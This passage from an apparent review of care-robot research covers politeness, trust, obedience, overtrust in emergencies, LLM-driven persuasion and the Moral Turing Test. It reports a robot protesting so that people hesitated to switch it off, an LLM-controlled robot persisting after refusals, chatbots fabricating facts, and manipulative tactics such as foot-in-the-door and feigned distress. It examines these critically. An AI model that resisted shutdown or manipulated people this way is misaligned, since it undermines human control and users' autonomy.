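| A nurse who has visited for years asks the patient to take her tablet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The care robot asks her to take it, in its first week | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| The care robot asks her to take it, after a year | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| The care robot asks to look in her mouth to check that she swallowed it, in its first week | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |

With these values, the new robot has to be more careful than the nurse, partly because it is a stranger and partly because the patient can switch it off. It can become a little more direct as she gets used to it. The formula doesn't define how many points separate an apology from a hint, though, and it gives a point of distance the same weight as a point of imposition. It also doesn't apply in emergencies, when Brown and Levinson accept that speakers should be blunt. If the patient reached for a second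 dose by mistake, the robot should say "Stop".

Some researchers think face is too strong a concept for our dealings with computers. Kaptelinin and colleagues reply that this may be true of websites but is less true of social robots. The objection also matters less when a robot makes a request of a person than when a person makes one of a robot, because the care robot's requests put the patient's face at risk.

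Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues (2026) studied whether people try to protect a robot's face, or social image, in *Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?* They asked 13 German speakers to assemble an IKEA shelf with either another person or a robot arm that hidden researchers controlled. Participants gave the arm direct instructions more often than they gave them to human partners, and also made more conventional polite requests, such as "Can you give it to me?" They asked human partners for information more often. But only seven people worked with the arm, and they may have instructed it more often just because it needed more instructions.

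The linguist Robin Lakoff proposed a simpler theory of politeness in 1973. Her rules are not to impose, to give people options, and to be friendly. The care robot could follow them by asking before it came to the bedside, letting the patient take the tablet now or with a cup of tea, and wishing the patient good morning. Engineers can also apply these rules to a machine that hardly speaks. For example, a robot arm can wait for permission before it moves a plate.

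### Measuring trust and compliance

Trust is willingness to rely on someone or something that could fail or harm you. Compliance is doing what a robot asks. Either can occur without the other. A patient could trust a care robot and still refuse a pill because it makes her dizzy, or she could distrust the robot and swallow the pill so that the robot will go away.

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle designed one that separates trust in a robot's ability from trust in its honesty and morals. Participants rate the robot on words such as "capable" and "reliable" for ability, and "sincere" and "ethical" for moral trust. A patient may be sure that a care robot will bring the right tablet but suspect that it repeats her conversations to her son. If a researcher asks her only how much she trusts the robot, her answer could refer to either kind of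 trust.

To measure compliance, researchers have to watch what people do, for example by counting how often they change a decision after a robot disagrees with them. They also need a comparison group, because some patients would take their medicine without being asked. Many experimenters instead ask people how persuasive a request sounds or whether they intend to follow it. These answers are easier to collect, but people often don't do what they intend, especially with medicine.

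### Polite robots make a better impression

In most experiments, people rate polite robots more highly. In one series of four, participants saw pictures or animations of a guard checking visitors at the entrance to a building. The 99 people in the first experiment, all living in the United States, rated a rather muscular metal robot on five-point scales. Its average friendliness rating was 3.52 when it spoke politely and 1.66 when it was impolite. The polite robot also seemed less intimidating (3.31 against 4.27) and fairer (3.20 against 2.41). The visitor's age and sex made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected people to mind more when the robot was rude to an old woman.

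The researchers then asked 118 people to rate the politeness of six ways to ask for a bag. "Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" scored 4.62 out of 5 after "Hello" but only 2.52 after "Stop". They used these ratings to write lines for a robot guard and a human guard, and participants responded to both in the same way. People seem to expect much the same manners from robots and humans, although they judge the two differently when a miner's life is at stake. Coelho and colleagues summarise the series as showing that the robots' manners mattered more to participants than their functions did.

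Another series, of eight studies, tested Lakoff's rules on robots that look nothing like people. The studies covered every combination of two robots (a large mechanical arm and a small wheeled robot with a tray), two age groups, and live or video presentation. The robots helped to set a table while following all three of Lakoff's rules, only the rule against imposing, or none of them. Participants reported more enjoyment, satisfaction and trust when the robot followed all three rules. Coelho and colleagues describe 50 participants, of whom the older adults had difficulty telling the three levels of politeness apart but still preferred the politest.

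Every participant in the table-setting studies saw all three versions, which makes small differences easy to notice. Someone who has just watched a robot ask permission may find the next one abrupt, even if it would have seemed fine on its own. A patient normally has one care robot and nothing to compare it with, so she may be less likely to notice such differences.

Some healthcare studies have varied other features of the robot along with its politeness. For example, Coelho and colleagues report that people found a nursing robot more trustworthy and acceptable when it communicated politely, but the robot also had animated eyes and a local accent or language, which may have contributed to the result.

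People don't always insist that a robot be polite. Kaptelinin and colleagues had 24 students sit at a table while a robot waiter served them and another customer, played by a researcher. The students generally disliked the waiter when it was rude, but often thought its rudeness was fairer and more justifiable if the other customer had been rude first. They were taking a master's course in human-robot interaction, so they may have thought about such questions more than most diners. In a focus group described in the same paper, older adults and their carers disagreed about whether a care robot should refuse a rudely worded request.

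### Whether people do what a polite robot asks

Politeness seems to help when a robot asks for a favour for itself. Kaptelinin and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to let a polite robot use a lift first or pass through a crowd. The results are mixed when the robot asks people to do something for their own benefit, as care robots usually do.

In *The Influence of Politeness Behavior on User Compliance with Social Robots* (2017), Lee, Kim and colleagues had Nao, the small humanoid that the Andersons programmed, give people healthcare advice. Participants who found the robot more polite saw less benefit in following its advice and had less intention of following it. The most effective combination was direct speech with polite gestures. Lee and colleagues point out that less polite speech is closer to a command or a strong recommendation. A patient who hears "You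 might like to take your tablet" may reasonably infer that the tablet isn't very important.

This experiment measured intentions, although other researchers have cited it as evidence about compliance. The best version of the care robot still had polite gestures, so the experiment also doesn't show that the robot should be rude. Even if firmer speech gets more patients to swallow their tablets, some of them may have had good reasons to refuse.

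The kind of politeness may matter as well. In one study, a humanoid robot reminded people to take medicine while they were busy with another task. The researchers recommended negative politeness (such as an apology), alone or mixed with positive politeness (such as a compliment), and advised against positive politeness by itself. This fits Brown and Levinson's theory fairly well, because an interruption mainly threatens a person's freedom to carry on with what she is doing, and an apology, unlike a compliment, addresses that threat.

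*Is this all you can do?* measured how hard twenty-four people exercised when a robot trainer encouraged them, politely or impolitely, to do squats. They found the polite trainer friendly, but they exercised harder and felt more competitive with the impolite one. Taunting may work for people who have agreed to exercise and can laugh at the robot. It would be a bad way to treat a frightened patient, and it might not get her to take a tablet.

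*Investigating Politeness Strategies and Their Persuasiveness for a Robotic Elderly Assistant* (Hammer, Lugrin and colleagues, 2016) compared eight wordings of three recommendations: to drink some water, open a window and go for a walk. Twenty adults aged 25 to 45 read them. Fourteen residents of a retirement home then heard them from Reeti, a small robot with a cartoonish face, though four found the session too tiring to finish. The table gives average ratings out of 7 for four of the wordings, illustrated with the water recommendation.

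| Wording | Polite (younger) | Persuasive (younger) | Polite (residents) | Persuasive (residents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drink some water" | 2.27 | 4.11 | 4.58 | 4.98 |
| "We should drink some water" | 4.98 | 4.64 | 5.10 | 4.97 |
| "How about drinking some water?" | 5.78 | 3.76 | 5.80 | 4.97 |
| "Did you think about drinking some water?" | 3.58 | 3.16 | 5.58 | 5.16 |

The younger adults thought the question was much politer than the command but no more persuasive. They rated "we should" as both polite and persuasive. The residents found all the phrasings fairly polite and persuasive, and the differences in persuasiveness were not statistically significant.

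The residents' results are too weak to show whether wording matters to older people. Only ten residents finished, and the analysis appears to count each of them three times, once per recommendation, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The residents also differed from the younger group in more than age, because they heard a robot instead of reading text. Hammer and colleagues suggest that a robot should use more convincing wording for prescribed medicine and more polite wording for a glass of water. This advice is sensible, but neither study required participants to drink anything.

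### When a friendly robot makes mistakes

Politeness may also affect what happens when a robot makes a mistake. *Understandable Robots* (2022) describes an experiment with a robot arm that was either polite or strict, though never rude, and that sometimes made errors. These errors harmed the interaction. In a study of talking driving assistants, Coelho and colleagues report that people preferred a polite assistant when everything was working, but felt that too much politeness got in the way after a failure.

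*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior in social human-robot interaction* (2026), a study in Science Robotics, examined people's internal responses when a friendly robot fails. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the design. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh". For the other half, it followed the same script but kept still and gave no such cues.

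Each man had three sessions with the robot, Pepper. He chatted with it for four minutes, then chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island. Pepper argued for an item he had not chosen. He also ranked five paintings and could change the ranking after Pepper criticised it. In the third session, Pepper began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and defend its choices with bad logic. The researchers surveyed the men after each session, counted how often they changed a decision to match Pepper's advice, and measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, in their saliva. A sensor on the forehead tracked activity at the front of the brain.

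Once the errors began, Pepper's influence on decisions fell by more than half, and reported trust dropped sharply for both versions. Activity rose in brain regions people use to work out what others intend, but only with the expressive robot. Men whose oxytocin was higher during its errors trusted it less and took its advice less often. The researchers think the men treated the expressive robot's mistakes as bad behaviour and the motionless robot's as malfunctions.

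Accounts of the study disagree about whether friendliness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* states that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), by four of the researchers, makes a similar claim in its title. Its text is more cautious, reporting that errors reduced people's trust in the robot and its influence on them whether or not it was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how their brains handled the errors. Drexel University also reports that trust fell for both robots, but adds that only the loss of trust in the expressive one carried over into the men's behaviour.

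The cautious version is better supported. The men answered the trust survey only once after the errors began, so it could show that trust fell further with one robot, but not that it fell faster. The chain from brain activity to oxytocin to distrust comes from exploratory analyses, which need repeating before anyone relies on them. The errors always came in the last session, when the men had been talking to a robot for a long time, so boredom may explain some of the change. Ayaz and colleagues add that they tested only young men and one design of robot.

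The study also isn't quite a test of politeness, because both versions of Pepper used the same words, and interrupting is rude as well as mistaken. It does suggest that a warm manner won't protect the care robot's reputation if it brings the wrong tablet.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the explanation is that experimenters have measured different things. Participants generally prefer polite robots when researchers ask for their impressions, but the advantage of politeness is less reliable when researchers ask participants what they would do or observe their behaviour. A person can prefer a polite robot trainer and still work harder for a rude one.

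Whether people meet the robot or only watch it also matters. Someone who sees a picture of a guard demanding a stranger's bag loses no freedom herself, so under Brown and Levinson's theory, she has little reason to resent the demand on her own behalf, though she may still judge it rude. In the table-setting studies, people reported more trust and enjoyment with a live robot than with a video of one. Many live studies rely on a hidden operator, but *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) reports a small face-to-face pilot study without an operator or scripted ways to recover from mistakes. These conditions are closer to those in which a patient would have to decide whether to trust a care robot.

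First meetings can be misleading too. Franziska Babel and colleagues put 57 people in virtual reality with a household robot whose tasks conflicted with theirs, and tested different ways for the robot to get them to give way. The differences in the first trial had disappeared by the second. If that is typical, many experiments have measured how people react to a novelty. The care robot will ask its patient to take a tablet more than 300 times a year, and after a few months she may not notice whether it says please, though she will still notice if it keeps bringing the wrong tablet.

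### Manners and character

Politeness is weak evidence of good character in people, because it takes some attention to notice that a request is unwelcome and some restraint to soften it, though con artists can do both. A robot's manners may be unrelated to its decisions. Participants in the table-setting studies chose between polite and plain versions of the same robot by pressing coloured buttons. A manufacturer could similarly give the care robot new phrases without changing the rule that determines when it calls the nurse. If a language model controls the robot, one system may produce both the phrasing and the decision, but it can still word a bad decision as politely as a good one.

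People don't reliably distinguish a robot's politeness from its fairness. Participants rated the robot guard as fairer when it was polite, although its politeness didn't show whether it treated visitors equally. A polite guard could therefore seem fairer even if it searched some visitors more often than others. Residents of the retirement home told Reeti about their families, and some tried to interpret its head movements, which were random. A questionnaire that separates "capable" from "sincere" can measure whether people think a robot is sincere, but not whether they are right.

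Lakoff's rule about giving options can apply to what a robot does as well as what it says. A care robot that asks whether the patient would like her tablet now or later gives her a real choice only if it waits when she says "later". If it alerts the nurse instead, its question was just a polite order. The patient can't tell which the robot will do until she says "later". A blunt robot that warned her, "If you refuse twice, I will call the nurse", would give her a better basis for trust than a polite one that didn't mention the nurse.

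## Persuasion, authority and moral influence by robots

A care robot that warns its patient it will call the nurse is using authority as well as politeness. The hospital has given it a job and the nurse will act on its reports, so the patient may feel that she ought to obey it. Researchers have studied robots' authority by having them order people to keep working, lead them out of buildings and dispute their decisions. People sometimes obeyed the robots more readily than seems sensible, but in other experiments a robot lost influence when researchers put it in charge.

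### Orders to keep working

In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram studied obedience by having an experimenter press volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) used a tedious task instead of shocks in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* They asked participants to rename computer files by hand, supposedly to provide data for a machine-learning system, and told them three times that they could stop whenever they liked. Half had a human experimenter, an actor in a lab coat. The other half had Nao, a 58 cm tall robot with a childlike voice, which a hidden person controlled.

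*Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), written by two of the researchers, describes what happened when participants tried to stop renaming files. The experimenter first replied, "Please continue. We need more data." If the participant insisted, the replies became firmer, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." The session ended when the participant still refused after that last reply, or after 80 minutes. With the human experimenter, 86% of participants lasted the 80 minutes, compared with 46% for the robot, Nao. Many argued with the robot or offered it a compromise. Some thought it might be broken but continued renaming files.

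The human clearly had more authority than Nao, and it isn't certain that Nao's authority was its own. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers' suggestion that people may shift authority from the robot to a person. A student who keeps working may be obeying the university that provided Nao. A follow-up study, *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), gives this some support. It compared a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half of the participants carried on for a robot after saying that they wanted to stop, and the researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed. If people had obeyed Nao because they thought it had a mind of its own, they should have obeyed a robot less when it seemed less autonomous.

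*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) used a harder task, finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images. A coach gave feedback and urged participants to keep practising when they asked to stop. The coach was a person, the humanoid robot Nao or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner), and was either in the room or on a video screen. People complied with a robot for up to 11 minutes, less than they did with a person. It made little difference whether the robot looked human or was in the room. The first study had only ten people in each of its six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the results were similar in a second group of people, who were used to a strict chain of command.

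Renaming files and searching radar images harm nobody, so these experiments show only that a robot can get people to keep doing tedious work. They don't test whether a robot could get people to hurt someone, as Milgram's experimenter seemed to.

### Following a robot through smoke

Paul Robinette and colleagues staged an emergency for *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the set-up. The 42 volunteers, mostly students, each followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove round in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing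 to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it perform badly. The other volunteers took part in small exploratory studies of different failures, and some followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still didn't leave by the way they had come in.

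The students had some reason to follow the robot to the back exit. The smoke was in the hallway that led to the familiar door, and a robot that is bad at finding a conference room might still have the right exit in its memory. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The students may have known they were in no danger, or they may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. These explanations don't make it sensible to head for a dark room blocked by furniture, but very few people faced that choice.

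Later experiments also suggest that people are willing to follow a robot in an emergency. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), which involved 112 people and an unexpected smoke alarm, about 95% followed a robot to a distant and less familiar exit. A robot may also be able to lead people away from a crowd. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which the crowd went a different way from the robot, and found that people were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions.

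By contrast, Georgia Tech notes that people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, and Pepper lost influence in the Science Robotics study once it began making mistakes. Simulation alone probably doesn't explain the difference. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports that people in virtual reality chose much the same exits as people in a matching real building and trusted the robot about as much.

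The timing of the mistakes seems to matter more. Pepper made its mistakes in the same session in which it gave advice. In the study by Robinette and colleagues, people stopped following the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself. The men who talked to Pepper also had time to think and had opinions of their own, whereas someone who opens a door onto smoke may have no better plan than the robot's. A patient who suddenly feels faint might likewise do whatever a care robot told her, even if it had brought the wrong tablet the day before.

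### Why putting a robot in charge can backfire

In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat had the robot Pepper try to change people's answers in difficult tests of attention and memory. In one test, described in Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, a volunteer listened to directions (up, down, left, right), guessed which square of a grid they led to, and then heard Pepper suggest a different square. Saunderson ran the session for half of the tasks and introduced Pepper as the volunteer's peer, while Pepper was in charge for the other half. People moved towards Pepper's suggestions more when it was a peer. It was also more persuasive when it controlled rewards than when it controlled penalties.

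This seems to conflict with the obedience studies, but Cormier and colleagues compared a robot in charge with a human in charge, not with a robot that lacked authority, so their results can't show whether authority helped Nao. The kind of influence also differed. Someone who runs an experiment can plausibly say whether it is over, so deferring to Nao about that made some sense. Being in charge of a memory test doesn't improve Pepper's memory, so it gave volunteers no more reason to believe its answers.

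*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) reviews earlier work on compliance with robots and calls the findings on authority mixed. Sembroski and colleagues found that people were more likely to comply with a robot that they perceived as having more authority than the experimenter. Hou and colleagues put participants in a team with a human and a robot, and whichever of the two had authority influenced them more. However, Jois and Wagner found that people complied less with punishments from a robot and might not accept its right to punish at all. Authority may therefore help a robot only where people think the robot is entitled to it. The results fit this explanation but don't really test it, because the experiments differ in so many other ways.

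Tall people tend to seem more authoritative and persuasive than short ones. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, tested whether the same is true of a robot that looks nothing like a person. After a computer task, 44 students were each waiting for course credit when a wheeled service table steered by a researcher rolled in, carrying a tablet computer. A message on the screen invited them to answer 300 more questions. The table was 95 cm tall for half the students and 132 cm for the rest. Students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short table and 80.6 for the tall one.

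The evidence for this large gap is weak. The result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), in an analysis that adjusted for the students' height and age. About as many students picked up the tablet from the tall table (15 of 22) as from the short one (17 of 22), and none gave the table's height as a reason for helping. Students reported more discomfort with the tall table, so the short one may have got more help because it was less intimidating.

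Psychologists call resistance to felt pressure reactance. According to a theory that Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, people who think that someone is threatening their freedom want to restore it, and may refuse something they would otherwise have agreed to. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that a sense of threatened autonomy may explain their results, although they also mention that people may have found Pepper domineering or doubted its right to be in charge. Reactance makes repeated requests risky. A patient who first refuses a tablet because it makes her dizzy may refuse it the third time because she is tired of being asked, and a robot that only counts refusals can't detect that her reason has changed.

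Sequential requests can get round this resistance. In the foot-in-the-door technique, the persuader starts with a request so small that almost anyone would agree, and then makes a larger one. People who have helped once often help again, perhaps because they want to be consistent. The door-in-the-face technique starts with a request the other person is sure to refuse, so that the real request looks like a concession. Faber and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment on the foot-in-the-door technique by Seungcheol Lee and Yuhua Liang as evidence that a robot's persuasive strategy can increase compliance. A care robot could use the technique by asking a patient to sit up, then to hold a glass of water, and then to take her tablet. Each step would feel voluntary, so she would have less to resist, but none would give her a reason to take the tablet.

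### Robots that write their own arguments

In most of these experiments, people wrote the robot's lines or chose them during the session, but a language model can write them as the conversation goes on. *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which a version of ChatGPT controlled Pepper's speech and gestures. Twelve participants each made three decisions. After each decision, Pepper argued for whichever option the participant had given the least, and the participant could question the robot before deciding again.

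| Decision | What participants divided | Typical suggestion | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities | 10 francs more | 6 of 12 |
| Education | 20 lessons among five school subjects | 1 or 2 lessons more | 7 of 12 |
| Nutrition | 400 grams among five kinds of food | Up to 50 grams more | 9 of 12 |

Participants complied in 22 of 36 attempts, or 61%. This is a poor estimate of how persuasive such robots are, because the changes were small, the money was imaginary, and no comparison group reconsidered its decisions without hearing from Pepper. Some people may move ten francs just because someone asks them to think again. Participants' general attitudes towards the topics didn't appear to change.

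The researchers also varied Pepper's clothes and whether the language model was given a description of them. One group met Pepper without clothes and complied in 6 of 12 attempts, while a second met it in a jacket and glasses and complied in 7. For a third group, the model was also given a description of Pepper's clothes and of its role as a professional adviser, and this group complied in 9. But each group had only four people, who made three decisions each, so one unusually agreeable person could account for the whole gap between 6 and 9. Vonschallen and colleagues therefore draw no statistical conclusions.

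The transcripts and interviews are more informative than the totals. One woman found Pepper too robotic to be persuasive but followed all three of its suggestions, so asking people whether a robot influences them may not reveal whether it does. Pepper kept arguing after another participant had clearly refused twice. The researchers had instructed the model to persist without compromise, but it gave up in two other conversations. A hospital that told such a robot to stop after two refusals would therefore need to check that it did.

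*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) proposes the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model to explain how these agents persuade people. The model begins with three kinds of information available to the agent: self-knowledge (its role and personality), user-knowledge (the person it is talking to) and context-knowledge (the subject and the surroundings). This information shapes what the agent says and how it says it. The person then forms an opinion of the agent and of its message, and these opinions determine whether their feelings, beliefs or behaviour change. For example, if a care robot had information that its patient was dizzy and about which heart drugs cause dizziness, it could suggest asking the doctor about a different drug. Without that information, it could only repeat that taking the tablets is important.

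In a first test, 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment decisions with a text chatbot rather than a robot. The chatbot was more persuasive when it had information about the user or the subject. Information about its own personality had no significant effect, though the study may have been too small to detect one. When the chatbot lacked information about the subject, it sometimes made things up. The test did not measure the machine's persuasive behaviour, which is the middle step in the model, because there is no reliable way to do so yet. The results therefore support a link between the information the machine has and how people respond, but not the model's full explanation of that link.

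The information about users included how likely they were to conform. That might help a chatbot choose its tactics, but it is irrelevant to which training plan is best for the person.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is much stronger evidence of influence on behaviour than a pilot study with imaginary francs. It also suggests that a care robot's language model might out-argue most patients, and perhaps nurses too.

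It is hard to predict whether a robot would keep this advantage. People can skim or reread a dense argument in a chatbot's message, but not one that a robot speaks aloud. Pepper misheard at least part of 92 of the 234 things people said to it, took about three seconds to reply, and couldn't be interrupted. Newer systems respond faster. A robot's body could, however, make it more persuasive. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* cites an experiment in which people were more likely to carry out an unusual request from a robot when it was physically present than when it was on a screen, although its own studies found only weak effects of presence. A patient also can't close a care robot as they could a chatbot, and the robot will be back the next day.

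### How robots can change moral judgements

A robot can also affect what people consider right without trying to persuade them. Suppose the patient's son tells the care robot to hide "the tablet" in her porridge, and there are two on the tray. If the robot asks, "Do you mean the heart tablet or the vitamin?", it implies that hiding either one would be fine, even though it hasn't agreed to do anything.

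In *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams explain how a robot could ask a clarifying question about a wrongful order even if its designers had given it a moral check. A robot can't evaluate an order until it knows what the order refers to, so its language software may ask the question before the moral check has run. In their experiments, such questions misled people about what the robot was willing to do and weakened their sense that the ordered action was wrong in that situation.

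The experiments measured people's judgements soon afterwards and in the same context, so they don't show that the robot changed anyone's general moral outlook. A human assistant who asked the same question might have a similar effect. But the care robot would talk to the son every time he visited, and a manufacturer could install the same software in thousands of homes. Jackson and Williams later tested a solution in which the robot morally evaluates each possible meaning of an order before it replies. The care robot would then refuse to hide either tablet, instead of first asking which one the son meant. In their experiment, this largely avoided both problems.

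Deliberate moral advice has been less effective. Boyoung Kim and colleagues, in *Robots as Moral Advisors* (2021), gave people a chance to earn extra money by cheating. Before they decided, a robot encouraged them to be honest by appealing to duty, to good character, or to the responsibilities of a person's role, an idea from Confucian ethics. Overall, the advice did not reduce cheating. The study found preliminary evidence that the appeal to duty worked better than the other two.

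Kim's participants would have lost money by following the robot's advice, while Jackson and Williams's participants lost nothing by saying what they thought was permissible. The participants in the cheating study presumably also knew already that cheating was wrong, so the robot told them nothing new. A clarifying question can influence people because it isn't presented as moral advice, so they have no obvious reason to resist it.

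Robots may have more moral influence when they respond to something that has just happened. Many voice assistants had been designed to deflect sexist abuse or play along with it. In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* (2021), Katie Winkle and colleagues showed schoolchildren a video of a female-presenting robot responding to such abuse from a man. They report that they made the robot more credible to girls and reduced gender bias among boys, though the effects depended in complicated ways on the gender of the people involved. In a later study with adults in several countries, a reasoned reply again improved the robot's credibility. These results are encouraging for robots that object to abuse, but they come from people's answers soon after watching a video, and it is not yet known whether the boys went on to treat girls better.

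### Refusal, protest and broken trust

A robot given a wrongful order can refuse it or try to change the mind of the person who gave it. Briggs and Scheutz studied this kind of persuasion in 2014, using a task in which people ordered a Nao robot to knock down three towers of aluminium cans. The robot had just built the red tower and said it was proud of it. It obeyed some participants without complaint, but with others it objected to destroying the red tower and acted increasingly distressed if they insisted. People who faced the protest were less likely to make the robot knock down the red tower and less comfortable giving the order.

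People have also hesitated to switch off a robot that objected. They took about three times as long to decide, and 13 of them left the robot on (World Economic Forum, 2018). People were more likely to leave it on if it had not behaved socially beforehand. The researchers thought the protest might have startled those participants more because they weren't expecting emotion from the machine.

These protests are effective partly because the robot appears to be suffering. If Nao feels nothing, that appearance is misleading, and Briggs and Scheutz discuss the ethical dangers of using displays of emotion to influence people. It also matters whether the robot can give reasons instead. Suppose the son orders the care robot to hide the tablet in the porridge. The robot could whimper, or it could say that his mother has refused the tablet and has a right to know what is in her food. The whimper might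 work better, but the son wouldn't learn from it why hiding the tablet was wrong, and he might well hide it himself once the robot had left the room.

Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Williams argue in *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019) that a robot should word a refusal so that it threatens a person's face, in Brown and Levinson's sense, in proportion to how wrong the order is. In their experiment, badly matched refusals made the robot seem too harsh, too direct or too polite, and people liked it less. If the son asked the robot to read out his mother's private letters, a mild "I'd rather not" could suggest that the robot's objection was a matter of taste.

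A robot that misuses its influence may lose it. In *Do Humans Trust Robots that Violate Moral Trust?* (2024), Zahra Rezaei Khavas and colleagues had 100 people do an online search task with a robot partner that either performed badly or violated their moral trust. People lost more trust in the robot after the moral violation, even though both failures had the same consequences for them. The care robot could therefore lose more of the patient's trust by tricking her into taking a tablet than by bringing it late. But she would lose trust only if she found out, and she might never do so if the robot manipulated her skilfully.

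### Persuading a patient who has refused

Suppose a patient refuses her heart tablet, though she understands what it is for and is thinking clearly. A care robot may still try to change her mind, as a good nurse would. It can do so while respecting her judgement, and staying silent would show her little respect if she didn't know that missing a dose was dangerous.

A robot trying to persuade a patient to take a tablet that makes her dizzy should give her reasons that bear on her decision. It could tell her what may happen if she misses the dose, or offer to ask the doctor whether a different drug would make her less dizzy. These would be reasons to reconsider even if they came from someone she disliked. A feigned whimper, or a series of small requests that ends with the tablet in her hand, could change what she does without giving her any such reason. One test is whether the method would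 still work if the robot told her what it was doing. A warning about missed doses would still work if the robot said it was warning her because she could end up in hospital. The small requests would probably fail if the robot said it had asked her to hold the glass first because people who agree to that usually go on to agree to the tablet.

This test doesn't settle every case. Flattery can work even on people who recognise it. Authority is also difficult, because it is sometimes a good reason to listen. If the patient's doctor recommends the tablet, the doctor's training is evidence that it will help her, and the robot may say so. But if the doctor doesn't know that she is dizzy this morning, the robot should not suggest that the doctor has recommended today's dose despite the dizziness. The evacuation studies suggest that she might not check whether this is true.

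A robot can use what it knows about a patient to respect her judgement or to bypass it. If she wants a clear head for her granddaughter's wedding, the robot could point out, if it's true, that missing several doses of her tablet might make her too ill to go. That connects the tablet to something she cares about. The robot could instead use the same fact to make her feel guilty, by telling her that her granddaughter would be ashamed of her. Information about how easily she gives in to pressure is different, because it has no bearing on whether she should take the tablet. A robot could properly use it only to be more careful with her.

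The robot also has to stop asking at some point. A second request an hour later is reasonable because the dizziness may have passed or she may have reconsidered. If nothing has changed, a third request gives her no new reason to take the tablet, and she may swallow it just to be left alone. The hospital would record that as a success, and it would count as one in most experiments on compliance. A better record would include whether she could explain afterwards why she had changed her mind, and whether she still agreed with her decision the next day.

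If the patient refuses again, the robot may still have to alert the nurse, because the nurse is responsible for her care. It should tell the patient that it is doing so and pass on her reason in her own words. The nurse can then discuss the dizziness with her and may find that the dose is wrong.

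## The Moral Turing Test and its variants

Before a hospital lets a care robot decide when to call the nurse, it needs a way to judge the robot's decisions. People disagree about ethics, so the hospital can't mark the robot against a list of correct answers. One proposal is to have judges compare a machine's moral answers or actions with a human's, without knowing which is which.

### From Turing's test to a moral one

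In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is the machine. The machine does well if judges can't reliably tell. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questions.

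Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted Turing's imitation game in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). In their Moral Turing Test, judges talk to a human and a machine about morality, and the machine passes if they identify it no more often than they would by guessing. The judges don't need to share an ethical theory, because they only have to decide which one is the machine.

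Allen and colleagues saw two problems with the Moral Turing Test. The first is that it rewards a machine for talking well about morality. That might satisfy a follower of Kant, who cares about the reasoning behind an act, but many people care more about what an agent does. Allen and colleagues therefore considered giving judges written descriptions of things that a human and a machine had actually done, without details that would reveal which was which. The second problem, which affects both versions, is that judges might recognise the machine because it behaves better than people do.

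Suppose a judge reads twenty pairs of records about patients who refused their tablets. In each pair, one record describes a human carer and the other the care robot. The carers are decent but tired, and they sometimes snap at a patient, forget to write down why she refused, or go home without telling anyone. The robot never does any of this, so the judge learns to pick it out by its better behaviour and identifies it 18 times, when guessing would give about 10. The robot fails the test because it behaves better than the carers, and it could have passed by being ruder to patients.

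Allen and colleagues therefore proposed a comparative form of the test, in which judges say whether the human or the machine acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't choose it significantly more often than the human. If the judge thought the carer had behaved worse in 14 of the 20 pairs, the robot would pass easily.

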